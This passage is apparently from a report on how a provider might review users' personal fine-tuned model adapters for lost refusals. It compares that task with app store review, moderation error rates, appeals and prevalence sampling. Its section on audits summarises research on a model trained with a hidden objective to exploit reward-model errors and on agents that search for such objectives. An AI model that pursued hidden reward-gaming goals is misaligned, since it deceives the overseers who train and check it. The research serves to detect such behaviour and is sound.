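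The delay seems to arise before a person sees the app. According to *Apples App-Store-Prüfprozess wird zum Nadelöhr* (2026), approval sometimes takes only minutes once a reviewer opens the app, which fits the estimate of about three minutes per app. Apple says it has expanded its use of automation, but it has not said how much time its reviewers now spend on an app or how often they are wrong.

The rejection rate has also fallen, from about 34% in 2017–2019 to 22% in 2025. Reviewers with less time may be letting more through, but it could equally be that developers now submit more routine updates.

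Some developers want Apple to stop reviewing every submission. Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, argues that reviewing bug fixes for established apps takes time away from catching fake password managers. He proposes a programme for trusted developers, as Tsai (2026) notes in *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing*. A provider of model variants could hardly rely on a user's good record in this way, because even a well-meaning user's next round of training may accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

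*KI-App-Flut* points out that many of the new apps are for a family or a club, yet Apple has to treat each as a product for millions of potential customers. Downloads have risen by only 2% in 2026, so the review cost per user of a typical new app is rising. A personal adapter is the extreme case because it has only one user.

### Moderators and agreement

Facebook's moderators have had even less time. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, counted about 15,000 of them, mostly employed by contractors, who reviewed some three million items a day. That is 1,400 items per person per week, or at most 1.7 minutes per item. Facebook's chief executive had acknowledged that reviewers made the wrong call in about one case in ten, which Barrett calculated to be 300,000 mistakes a day. These numbers are old, and platforms have since automated more of the work, but they are still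 a useful indication of how accurately people review at this speed with written rules and constant practice.

An error rate for moderators measures how often they disagree with whoever decides the right answer. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes a Facebook contractor in Arizona where a second worker rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions. Facebook's target was 95% accuracy, and the Arizona site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

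People seem to agree less about the answers of language models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that researchers and paid workers agreed on which of two replies was better only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Choosing between two decent replies is harder than recognising instructions for a bomb, so reviewers of variants should agree more often than this. But many flagged replies will be borderline, such as general information about poisons, and a provider should expect its reviewers to disagree often about those.

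### What a reviewer of a variant can look at

A personal adapter has no stated purpose to compare it with, and a reviewer cannot read its weights, so the only practical way to judge it is by the text it produces.

A reviewer would naturally start with the replies that led the software to flag the variant, shown beside the base model's replies to the same requests. If each reply is 200 words long and the reviewer reads 240 words a minute, a pair takes about 1 minute 40 seconds, so the reviewer can read 18 pairs in half an hour. If the software picks the pairs at random and the variant wrongly answers a share q of harmful requests, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one such answer in n pairs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

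| Time per variant | Pairs read | Chance of seeing a failure if q = 5% | Chance if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 minutes | 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 12 minutes | 7 | 30% | 79% |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 60% | 98% |

A person working at the pace of Apple's reviewers in late 2026 would usually miss even a serious loss of refusals. Half an hour is enough to notice such a loss but not to measure it. With 18 pairs, the estimate of q has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the reviewer could not reliably tell a variant that fails 15% of the time from one that fails 25%. If the provider's limit lies between the two, applying it requires reading hundreds of replies, which only software can do.

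The reviewer is more useful for checking the software's judgement. The provider should show them the replies that the judge model scored as worst instead of a random selection. A person would see at once that the repeated fragments in Paul's experiment, which a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, were no help to anybody. They might also notice that a reply about explosives merely summarises a chemistry textbook. These checks take minutes and are much like the app reviewer's work on context. But the reviewer sees only what the software has selected, and will not discover a kind of harm that the test prompts didn't cover.

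To find that, the reviewer has to invent requests, follow up odd answers, and perhaps search the training data. App reviewers also investigate to some extent. The district court heard that Apple's staff had found new kinds of threat and well-hidden features that automated tools had missed. But an app has a limited number of screens and buttons, while a language model accepts any text.

### Audits of single models

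*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can investigate a model. Companies often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its replies. The researchers taught their language model about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. In effect, its hidden objective was to please reward models even where they were wrong.

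Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model whose objective they did not know. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts, and examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

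This is encouraging for a provider that trains its own adapters, because it has the same access as the successful teams, unlike most model hubs. But the experiment was small, with only four teams and one model, and the teams were specialists. A reviewer checking for refusal loss also has an easier task in one respect, because the reviewer knows what to look for and the teams did not.

The larger obstacle is staff time. If one person spent three eight-hour days on every flagged variant in the example fleet, the 27,800 flags from the screening stage would take 667,200 hours. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is nearly 400 people for a year. This estimate assumes one reviewer per variant, but the teams in the experiment each had more than one member.

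Researchers have therefore tried to automate the investigation with agents, which are language models that can run tests and use tools on their own. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same model that the four teams had examined. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Shenoy and colleagues' investigator, which used an introspection adapter, reached 59%, but it was tested on different models and with different tools, so the difference is not an exact measure of progress.

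All of these models had planted faults, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would report a problem in a model that had none. In the example fleet, 35% of the flagged variants are acceptable, and an agent that always reported a problem couldn't separate those from the rest, however high its success rate. Before relying on an agent to clear flags, a provider would have to test it on many ordinary adapters.

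For now, agents are probably most useful as assistants to human reviewers. An agent could spend an hour questioning a flagged variant and give the reviewer the five most worrying exchanges. The reviewer can verify these by reading them, which is far easier than finding them.

### Hours for the example fleet

At 30 minutes each, the 27,800 flags would take 13,900 hours to review, or about eight full-time reviewers for a year. If the provider retrained every adapter monthly and the screen flagged the same number each time, the provider would need about 98 reviewers. That is a fifth of Apple's review team at the time of the trial, although the service has only a million users and Apple's store has 850 million visitors a week. Human review of all million variants once, as Apple does with apps, would take 500,000 hours, or about 294 people for a year.

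The benefit to the provider depends on the reviewers' accuracy. Suppose they are wrong in one case in ten, like Facebook's moderators, and that this rate is the same for acceptable and unsafe variants. Of the 9,800 acceptable variants that the screen flagged, they would clear 8,820 and wrongly block 980. Of the 18,000 unsafe ones, they would block 16,200 and wrongly clear 1,800. Human review would prevent nine-tenths of the wrongful blocks but raise the number of missed unsafe variants from 2,000 to 3,800. The provider could limit that increase by having a second person check every decision to clear a variant, which would add 10,620 reviews and about 5,300 hours.

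### Reading a user's conversations

A reviewer would learn the most from a sample of the user's real conversations, which would show what the variant does for that user and whether an unusual answer makes sense in context. A nurse may have good reason to ask about lethal doses, and an adapter trained on a nurse's history may answer such questions more readily than the base model. A reviewer who didn't know the user was a nurse could easily mistake this for a fault.

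But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. App reviewers seldom face this problem because developers can give them a test account, and moderators mostly see what somebody chose to post. The provider already stores the conversations, but most users would find it much more intrusive for a stranger to read them. If reviewers read conversations for every flag, they would read those of 9,800 people whose variants were acceptable. Many of the other 18,000 users would have done nothing wrong either.

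Reading only the replies to test prompts is less intrusive, but it can still reveal private information. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so an adapter trained on one person's history may mention a child's name or a diagnosis in reply to an unrelated request. The Meta-LoRA paper advises restricting a personal adapter to its user's own sessions. If a provider followed that advice literally, a reviewer could not test the adapter.

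Software could remove names and other personal details before a reviewer sees the text, though it would make mistakes. An expert witness for Epic agreed at the trial that computers had no general way to tell which things a user typed were private. Language models have since become much better at this, but a rare illness or an unusual job can identify someone even after the software removes their name.

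A sensible rule would be for reviewers to start with test replies, with personal details removed, and read real conversations only if the user agrees. When the provider flags a variant, it could ask the user either to let a reviewer read the conversations or to go back to the base model for the time being. A hostile user would refuse, which would keep the conversations from the reviewer but also take the unsafe adapter out of use. Users with acceptable variants would also have to give up their adapters if they wanted to keep their conversations private.

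## Wrongful blocks: what rejections, appeals and reversals show

In the example fleet, reviewers who are wrong in one case in ten would block 980 acceptable variants, and the provider would not know which ones. App stores and platforms rely heavily on complaints to find their wrongful blocks. They also publish how many items they reject, how many decisions people appeal and how many they reverse, but none of these figures is an error rate.

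### Rejections at Apple

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9,100,620 submissions and 2,093,244 rejections, or 23%. Relatively few rejections concerned danger to users. Apple cited its safety guidelines 151,159 times and its performance guidelines 1,354,418 times. The performance guidelines cover problems such as unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions. One submission can break several guidelines, so total citations across all guidelines exceed total rejections.

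Apple also approved 387,087 submissions after a rejection, but it doesn't separate correct rejections from mistaken ones. One developer may have fixed a crash, in which case the rejection was right. Another may have explained a feature that the reviewer had misunderstood, or changed nothing and got a more lenient reviewer. Apple also counts submissions, not apps, so an app that failed four times and passed on the fifth attempt presumably adds four to the rejections and one to the later approvals. Some developers with acceptable apps will have given up after the first rejection, so their submissions count only as rejections.

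### One company, many reversal rates

Developers can appeal rejections, but Apple's annual figures cover only appeals against app removals and developer account closures. In 2025 developers appealed 26,305 removals and Apple restored 423 apps. Text copied from Apple's report shows 42,312 restorations, more than the number of appeals, because a footnote number runs into the figure.

Apple publishes other reversal rates under European law, and they are mostly much higher.

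| What people contested | Period | Cases | Reversed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App removals, worldwide | 2025 | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
| Closed developer accounts, worldwide | 2025 | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% |
| Restrictions on business users, EU | July 2024 to July 2025 | 48 | 5 | 10% |
| All decided complaints, EU | July to December 2024 | 1,073 | 228 | 21% |
| All decided complaints, EU | January to June 2025 | 1,003 | 179 | 18% |
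| Removals and reduced visibility, EU | January to June 2026 | 828 | 236 | 29% |
| Suspended or closed accounts, EU | January to June 2026 | 370 | 8 | 2.2% |

Fraud probably explains most of the low rates of successful appeals. Apple says that most of the removals developers appeal were for illegality or fraud, so it rejects most of these appeals. It closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, 192,702 of them for fraud. Scammers lose nothing by appealing, and the appeal might succeed. Apple's explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the findings of fraud were correct, and Apple decided both the original cases and the appeals.

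Apple's EU totals for 2024 and 2025 cover a much wider mix of complaints, including those about removed user reviews and restricted advertisements as well as developers' cases. They also include complaints connected with reports of illegal content, so some reversals may be cases where Apple took down something it had first left up, correcting a missed item rather than a wrongful block.

PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* reports that Apple fully reversed 29% of contested removals and 2.2% of contested account closures in 2026. Across both groups, it reversed 244 of 1,198 cases, or 20%. This combined rate is close to the overall rates of earlier years, but it depends heavily on the mix of removals and closures and doesn't describe either group.

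A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. The best evidence is Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which an EU regulation on business users of online platforms requires. It gives a reason for every reversal. Over five years, Apple received 211 complaints and reversed 22 decisions, or about 10%. In 15 of the 22 cases, the developer had fixed a problem, promised improvements or settled a dispute with another company. In five, Apple's own investigation found evidence in the developer's favour, and in the other two the developer supplied information that may have exposed a mistake. So Apple found an apparent error of its own in only 2% to 3% of the complaints.

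### Who appeals

Even if every reversal did correct a mistake, the reversal rate would still depend on who chose to appeal. Let e be the share of removals that are wrongful, a the share of wrongly blocked people who appeal, and b the share of rightly blocked people who appeal. If whoever decides the appeals is always right, then

reversal rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

The reversal rate equals e only if both groups are equally likely to appeal. The table uses invented appeal rates to show what happens to 10,000 removals, 1,000 of them wrongful, when one group is more likely to appeal than the other.

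| | Mostly the wrongly blocked appeal | Mostly the rightly blocked appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals appealed | 200 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Correct removals appealed | 180 of 9,000 | 1,800 of 9,000 |
| Reversal rate, perfect appeal decisions | 53% | 2.7% |
| Reversal rate, one appeal decision in ten wrong | 52% | 12% |

The true error rate is 10% in every cell. The left-hand column might describe people who have lost their holiday photographs, and the right-hand column a store with many scammers. In the bottom right-hand cell, 180 of the 225 reversals restore items that were rightly removed.

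Very few people appeal. In the first half of 2025 Apple took 17.7 million moderation measures in the EU and received 1,337 complaints, about one for every 13,000 measures. Most of the measures concerned fake reviews and fraudulent accounts, whose owners had little basis for a complaint. But an honest customer whose review was removed might not have noticed, or might not have thought it worth the time to complain.

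### YouTube in 2020

A change in the number of reversals can still be informative if people remain about as willing to appeal. The best-known case is YouTube's in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. With far fewer moderators at work, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. The company later said that it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and chose the latter.

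YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second. Appeals also roughly doubled, so uploaders still contested fewer than 3% of removals. But YouTube reinstated about 160,000 videos on appeal in the second quarter, up from 41,000 in the first, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%.

Successful appeals rose fourfold, while removals did not quite double. Unless wrongly blocked uploaders had become much more willing to appeal, the software was wrong in a larger share of removals than the software and moderators together had been. If anything, uploaders had less reason to appeal. Strikes can lead to the loss of a channel, but YouTube generally did not issue them for videos that no person had reviewed. By September, YouTube was returning more of the work to human moderators.

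These figures don't show the error rate in either quarter. Reinstated videos were 1.4% of removals in the second quarter, which is roughly the minimum error rate. The true rate could have been several times higher, since more than 97% of removals went uncontested.

### Checking a sample of removals

The alternative to relying on appeals is to check a random sample of removed items, which can find wrongful removals whether or not anybody complained. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now does this. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label the sampled items again, and the company calculates the share that did break its rules. This share is called precision and is the same as the share of flags that are right. Two people may label an item, with a third to settle disagreements.

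In January 2025 Meta said that one or two of every ten items it removed in December 2024, when it was removing millions a day, might have been removed by mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* repeated the estimate. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gave the first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct: more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

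Meta reported that about one in ten of its removals was wrong, and that it mistakenly removed fewer than one in a thousand of all the items people posted. The second rate is much lower because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. The first rate matters more to someone whose post has been removed, and the second to someone deciding whether to post. Even the lower rate amounts to many posts. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's count for the third quarter of 2025 as more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, together over half a million a day.

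It is less clear how much Meta's judgement has improved. The estimate for December 2024 left out action against large-scale spam attacks, and the later figures may include more spam, which is easier to recognise. Meta had also stopped looking as actively for less serious violations and waited for users to report them. A company that removes only obvious violations will make fewer wrongful removals even if it is no better at judging difficult cases. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent material rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, an increase Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

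An average can also hide a high error rate in one category. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company measures precision separately for each kind of violation. Suppose a platform removes 200 million items as spam with 95% precision, and 8 million as incitement to violence with 70% precision. Overall precision is 94%, and applying that figure to the incitement removals would give an estimate of about 480,000 wrongful ones. The actual number would be 2.4 million, and many of those posts might be political speech.

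The error rate can also change abruptly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period. A company that sampled once a year could easily miss such a spike.

### Error rates for automated decisions

Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* summarises TikTok's EU report for the second half of 2025, when the company removed about 112 million items. Software made 93.8% of these decisions without prior human review, and TikTok says it later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as accurate. The remaining 2.4% would be about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months.

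Whether 2.4% is a good estimate depends on what "confirmed" means. If TikTok rechecked a random sample, the figure is comparable to Meta's. If it counted every decision that nobody had overturned, the figure is only a minimum, like YouTube's 1.4%. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million (4.8%) after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That rate is twice the error rate in the EU report, which gives some reason for caution, although the worldwide figures leave out comments and include removals by people.

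Such figures are a poor basis for ranking companies. The EU introduced a common format for transparency reports in 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports from the eight largest social media platforms and found that all eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million inhabitants. Earlier research had found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but did not describe their decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database. An error rate for automated decisions means little if a company is inconsistent about which decisions were automated.

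### Disputes that go outside the company

People in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, where the platform's staff have no part in the decision. One objection to the companies' figures therefore doesn't apply to these bodies' results, but the results come from an even narrower selection of cases.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. It also reports that independent bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed.

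Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre counts 88% of them as overturning the platform's decision, but most of these were default decisions. If a platform fails to send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user without seeing it, and it did so in 72% of all its decisions. Where it did review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Most of those cases concerned posts that a platform had left up. In the nearly 600 cases about removed content, it disagreed 52% of the time.

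One of them came from a Czech photographer, who complained in December 2025 after Facebook took down their artistic nude. Both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required, and the centre recommended restoring the picture for adults. Facebook restored it in March 2026.

For Facebook alone, the centre overturned 55% of the removals it reviewed, while Meta estimated from its own sampling that about 10% of removals in the same period were wrongful. Both figures can be right, because with e at 10% the formula gives a reversal rate of 55% if wrongly blocked people are about eleven times as likely as rightly blocked people to have their case reviewed. That is quite plausible when bringing a case means finding the centre's website, filling in a form and waiting 65 days on average. Some of the gap may also arise because the centre reads Meta's rules differently from Meta's labellers, or because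 platforms sent it the content in only about a third of the disputes over removals, and those disputes may not be typical.

### Wrongful blocks that nobody notices

In all these cases, most of the people affected could at least find out what had happened. The photographer, for example, knew that the picture was gone. A user whose provider silently falls back on the base model gets no such sign. The answers may be longer than the user likes, or explain things that the adapter had learned to leave out, but because chatbots' answers vary from day to day, the user may not realize that the adapter is missing.

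The nearest precedent is what users call a shadow ban, where a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without telling them. The European Commission lists shadow bans among the decisions that users can challenge under the Digital Services Act, but this right is of little use to people who don't know their posts were restricted. Appeals Centre Europe, which is outside the platforms, began accepting disputes about restricted content only in March 2026, more than a year after its first disputes about other decisions.

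In the example fleet, the provider blocks 17,180 variants after human review, of which 16,200 are unsafe and 980 are acceptable. If 5% of the blocked users notice a change and complain, the provider receives 859 complaints, 49 of them from wrongly blocked users. If one in a thousand of the other users also complains that month about dull or unhelpful replies, for unrelated reasons, that adds about 980 complaints. The roughly 1,840 complaints would look like ordinary grumbling about quality, and fewer than 3% would come from wrongly blocked users.

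If the provider did compare the complaints with its record of blocks, it would have an advantage over Apple and Facebook, because users of personal adapters mostly can't tell whether theirs is unsafe. Wrongly and rightly blocked users should therefore be about equally likely to complain. If they are, a and b are equal and the reversal rate is close to the error rate. Here it would be 49 out of 859, or 5.7%, the same as the share of all blocks that are wrongful. Hostile users would make this estimate somewhat less accurate, because they know their adapters are unsafe.

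Telling users about a block would produce far more complaints. It would also alert hostile users that the provider had caught them, and let them try again with different training data. Telling users still seems worthwhile for personal adapters, where most unsafe variants are probably accidents. A harder problem is that an honest user may not know what to say in an appeal. An app developer can explain their app, but the user has never seen the test replies that led to the block and may have no idea why an adapter trained on their questions about gardening would answer requests about poisons. The provider would have to tell the user at least the category of the problem and perhaps show them one or two replies.

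Most successful complaints by Apple's business users came after the user had fixed the problem. A user whose adapter was blocked might be able to do something similar, by leaving a few months of conversations out of the training data and having the provider train a new adapter. If the provider recorded approval of the new adapter as a reversal, it would overstate its own mistakes, just as counting all 22 of Apple's reversals as mistakes would overstate Apple's.

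A block can also be wrongful when the provider applies its own limit correctly, and rechecking it against that limit would not reveal the problem. The adapter of the nurse who asks about lethal doses may really exceed the limit, but blocking it would still deprive the nurse of a useful tool for no good reason. Meta's precision figures leave out such cases because the labellers apply Meta's rules, and Appeals Centre Europe mainly checks whether a platform followed its own policies. A provider would have to record separately the cases where its reviewers thought the rule gave the wrong result.

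### What a provider would have to record

The provider has to keep the adapters it blocks in order to learn its error rate. Missing content was the reason for nearly three-quarters of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions. The eight platforms sent the EU's public database 630 million records of decisions in the second half of 2025, but, as Trujillo and colleagues note, each record contains only facts about the decision and no link to the post, so an outsider can't check whether the decision was right. At 17 megabytes each, 17,180 blocked adapters would take up about 290 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. Keeping them raises a privacy concern, because an adapter may contain details of a user's life. A time limit on storage would help, as long as it left enough time for an appeal and a recheck.

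For each adapter, the provider would need to store the test prompts and replies, the scores, the limit in force, the version of the screen and the reviewer's reason. Without the version, it could not trace a sudden rise in blocks to a bug. It would also need to record the dates when each user got the base model, whether it had told them, and any complaints they made during that time, even those that didn't mention the adapter.

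The provider could then recheck a random sample of blocked variants. Running all 1,523 prompts from Yoshida and colleagues' study on 400 of the 17,180 would require about 609,000 replies, compared with 1.5 billion for the whole fleet. People who don't know the first decision should judge the borderline cases, because knowing it might make them more likely to agree with it. If 5.7% of all blocks are wrongful, the sample should contain about 23 wrongful blocks. From that count, the provider could estimate that the true share is roughly between 3.4% and 8%, or between 600 and 1,400 users. That range is narrow enough to show whether the reviewers are doing badly.

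A sample of 400 blocked users is too small to show which groups are wrongly blocked most often. If 1,000 of the blocked users work in health care, the sample will include about 23 of them. If 40% of their blocks were wrongful, they would account for 400 of the 980 wrongful blocks, but the provider could hardly measure that rate from 23 cases. For small groups, Meta uses the precision of the next larger category, which would hide this problem. A separate sample of health workers would reveal it, but the provider would first have to identify them from their conversations or by asking users.

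The record also has to follow users over time, because the monthly error rate doesn't show whether the same people are blocked repeatedly. With monthly retraining and the same error rates, the provider wrongly blocks about 980 users each month. If these mistakes are independent, about 11,700 different users a year each lose their adapter for about a month. If the screen reacts to something lasting, such as a user's profession or language, the same 980 people might never have a working adapter.

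## Missed items: estimating them by sampling

Users have some reason to complain when a provider wrongly blocks them, but they have none when their adapter answers harmful requests, and they may never find out that it does. The provider therefore has to look for unsafe variants to find out how many it has released.

The number of items a company blocks can't be used to estimate how many it missed. If a platform removes twice as much this year as last year, its screening may have improved, or people may have posted twice as much bad material, in which case it probably missed twice as much too. In April 2026, after outsiders had found apps in its store that undress people in photographs, Apple told 9to5Mac that it had proactively rejected and removed many such apps, which could be true whether five or five hundred remained.

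Percentages can mislead in the same way. Facebook (2021) said that, of the hate speech it removed, it found over 97% before any user reported it, but conceded that this rate doesn't show how much it misses. Suppose a platform removes 100 hateful posts, 97 of which its software found first, and overlooks another 900. Its rate is 97%, although it has removed only a tenth of the hateful posts.

A random sample of released items avoids this problem because it includes missed items in proportion to how common they are. Facebook has called the resulting figure, prevalence, its most important metric.

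### How Meta measures prevalence

Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to air quality, which regulators judge by the share of the air that is a pollutant such as nitrogen dioxide. Meta samples views, counting one view each time a piece of content appears on somebody's screen. Posts with more views are therefore more likely to be sampled, and posts that nobody saw are never sampled. Reviewers look at each sampled post in full and label it as violating or not, with the same double-checking as for precision. To estimate prevalence, Meta divides the estimated number of violating views by the estimated number of all views, and it publishes the result as a range with 95% confidence.

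In the second quarter of 2026, Meta estimated the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%, or seven to eight views in every 10,000. It had been 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta credits the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose over the same period from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events.

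Ranges this narrow take a lot of labelling. To estimate a prevalence p to within a margin d, a simple random sample needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

views. With p at 0.075% and d at 0.005 percentage points, that is about 1.15 million. Meta reduces the number by stratified sampling, which means drawing more heavily from places where violations are more likely.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that uses software to favour risky and widely seen items when it draws each day's sample. A language model then labels the items, and the researchers check its labels against a set with known answers. Because some items are more likely to be sampled than others, each item has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

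Suppose software rates 10,000 of a million views as risky. The company samples one in ten of those and one in a thousand of the rest, which gives 1,000 risky views and 990 others. If reviewers find 60 violations in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 60 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,600 violating views, or 0.16%. The estimate is right on average even if the software is bad at recognising risk, but it is then less precise, because each violation found in the second group counts as a thousand.

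Some violations are so rare that the sample contains too few to estimate their prevalence. For these, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as "no more than four views in 10,000". A provider of model variants will often be able to give only an upper limit too.

Measured prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the sample. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflows. Reviewers need to label only one more view in 3,000 as a violation to raise measured prevalence by 0.03 percentage points.

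Meta's measure covers more than 90% of views on the two platforms but leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. A user's chats with a personal model are much more like those conversations than like public posts, so Meta's practice is not a precedent for sampling those chats.

### Outside tests of app stores

Outsiders can test an app store because anyone can download the apps. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) is the widest measurement, though it is now old. It used a security company's records of 7.9 million apps on 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. Between 10% and 24% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app, a category that includes malware and less dangerous nuisances. Google's store accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of installations of unwanted apps.

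Those two shares imply that an installation from Google's store was about 30% as likely to be unwanted as one from elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the store had the best defences of any source, yet most unwanted apps came from it because most apps did. Review can therefore work fairly well and still let through more bad items than all unreviewed channels combined.

More recent tests have looked for one kind of app. *Broken Promises*, a January 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies, covered apps that undress people in photographs. The testers searched Apple's and Google's stores for terms such as "nudify", added apps from a list shared by CNBC, and tried them on pictures of AI-generated women. They found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, including 38 in both, that could show a woman nude or in minimal clothing. Both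 stores prohibit sexual content, and Google explicitly bans apps that claim to undress people.

These counts are minimums. The testers went looking for offending apps, so the counts don't measure the share of apps that offend, and the group thought it had probably found only a fraction of the offending ones. Its second investigation, in April, did measure a share. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* tested every app that appeared in the top ten results for seven search terms, including "face swap" and "adult AI". In Apple's store, 18 of the 46 apps (39%) could digitally undress women, as could 20 of the 49 (41%) in Google's.

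Those percentages come from suggestive searches, so the share in the whole store must be far lower. The testers used only free features, so they may have missed some offending apps. They may also have counted some apps that others would accept. The group objected to pictures of women in bikinis as well as nudes, and the developer of one chatbot app replied that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition". After the investigation, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven, which suggests they accepted at least some of the findings.

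Testing a whole category gives a clearer result. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand, according to the publication Indicator. These apps put one person's face on a picture of another. The researchers could use 109 of them (70%) to make a fake nude of someone without that person's consent. Another 16 blocked only some attempts, and the remaining 30 (19%) blocked all of them.

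The testers didn't need special skill or access. They typically uploaded a photograph and typed a short instruction or supplied a second picture, which an app reviewer could do in a few minutes. But most face-swap apps present themselves as a way to amuse friends, and they would pass a check that they do what their descriptions promise. To find the problem, a reviewer has to try something the developer didn't mention.

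### Custom GPTs

The closest case among customised language models is OpenAI's store of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with written instructions and sometimes reference files. The weights stay the same, so a custom GPT isn't a model variant in the sense used here, but anyone can make one, and the store lists them under a usage policy.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 GPTs automatically in *Towards Safer Chatbots*. Their software wrote prompts meant to provoke policy violations, sent them to each GPT, and had another language model judge the replies. About 59% of the GPTs showed signs of non-compliance.

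The researchers chose three kinds of GPT that a policy was likely to affect (romantic, cybersecurity and academic), so this figure is not an estimate for the whole store. The figure also depends on how a tester counts. A GPT that gives one bad answer to several provocative prompts may be a minor problem, and more prompts would presumably have produced a higher percentage.

The researchers traced most of the violations to the underlying model, which behaved much the same without the customisation. A provider that tested only its variants could easily blame the adapters for the base model's failings. Blocking those adapters would not help, because the fallback would give the same answers. This is why the example fleet's limit applies to refusal loss.

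### Refusal loss among public fine-tunes

Few studies have measured refusal loss in models uploaded by strangers. *Safety Direction Adapter* measured it in two families of small models, using 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts. Five of the tests covered harmful requests in general, and three judge models labeled each reply by majority vote. The researchers put every score on a scale where higher is better, then subtracted each variant's score from its base model's.

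Eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower than it on the safety tests. One of the eight was the original Llama-3.2-1B, from which Meta made the Instruct model. It had no instruction training and scored 17.5 points lower. The other seven lost an average of 3.1 points, with results ranging from a loss of 14.2 to a gain of 6.2, and five of them lost between one and six. In the second family, based on a small Qwen model, the fine-tunes showed no average loss of safety. Their main fault was refusing more harmless requests than their base did.

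These losses are much smaller than those in Seth and colleagues' experiments. A limit of 20 points would have failed 10 of the 16 variants in those experiments but none of the eight Llama models. The gap shows how little anyone can say about a typical base rate, but it doesn't prove that public fine-tunes are safer than laboratory ones, because the two studies used different models and tests.

One result casts doubt on the scores. The Llama group included an "abliterated" model, meaning its maker had tried to remove its refusals by editing the weights. It lost only 1.9 points, less than a model trained on programming. Perhaps the edit barely worked, or the base model already answered so many of the test requests that it had few refusals to lose. A reviewer who relied on the average score would still have passed a variant that its maker intended to be unsafe.

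The selection also limits what the study can show about other models. The researchers began with about 2,700 models derived from four bases, narrowed them to about 1,300 by keyword, had a language model rate the documentation, and then picked a varied handful from the best documented, deliberately including some unsafe ones. This is a sensible way to get a range of cases, but a random sample would include many undocumented models.

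Drawing a random sample from the hub would not be hard. Laufer and colleagues obtained their list of models through the hub's programming interface, a thousand at a time. A researcher could pick several hundred fine-tuned language models at random from such a list. Picking them in proportion to their downloads would come closer to Meta's method, because it would measure what people use.

### What a run of clean answers proves

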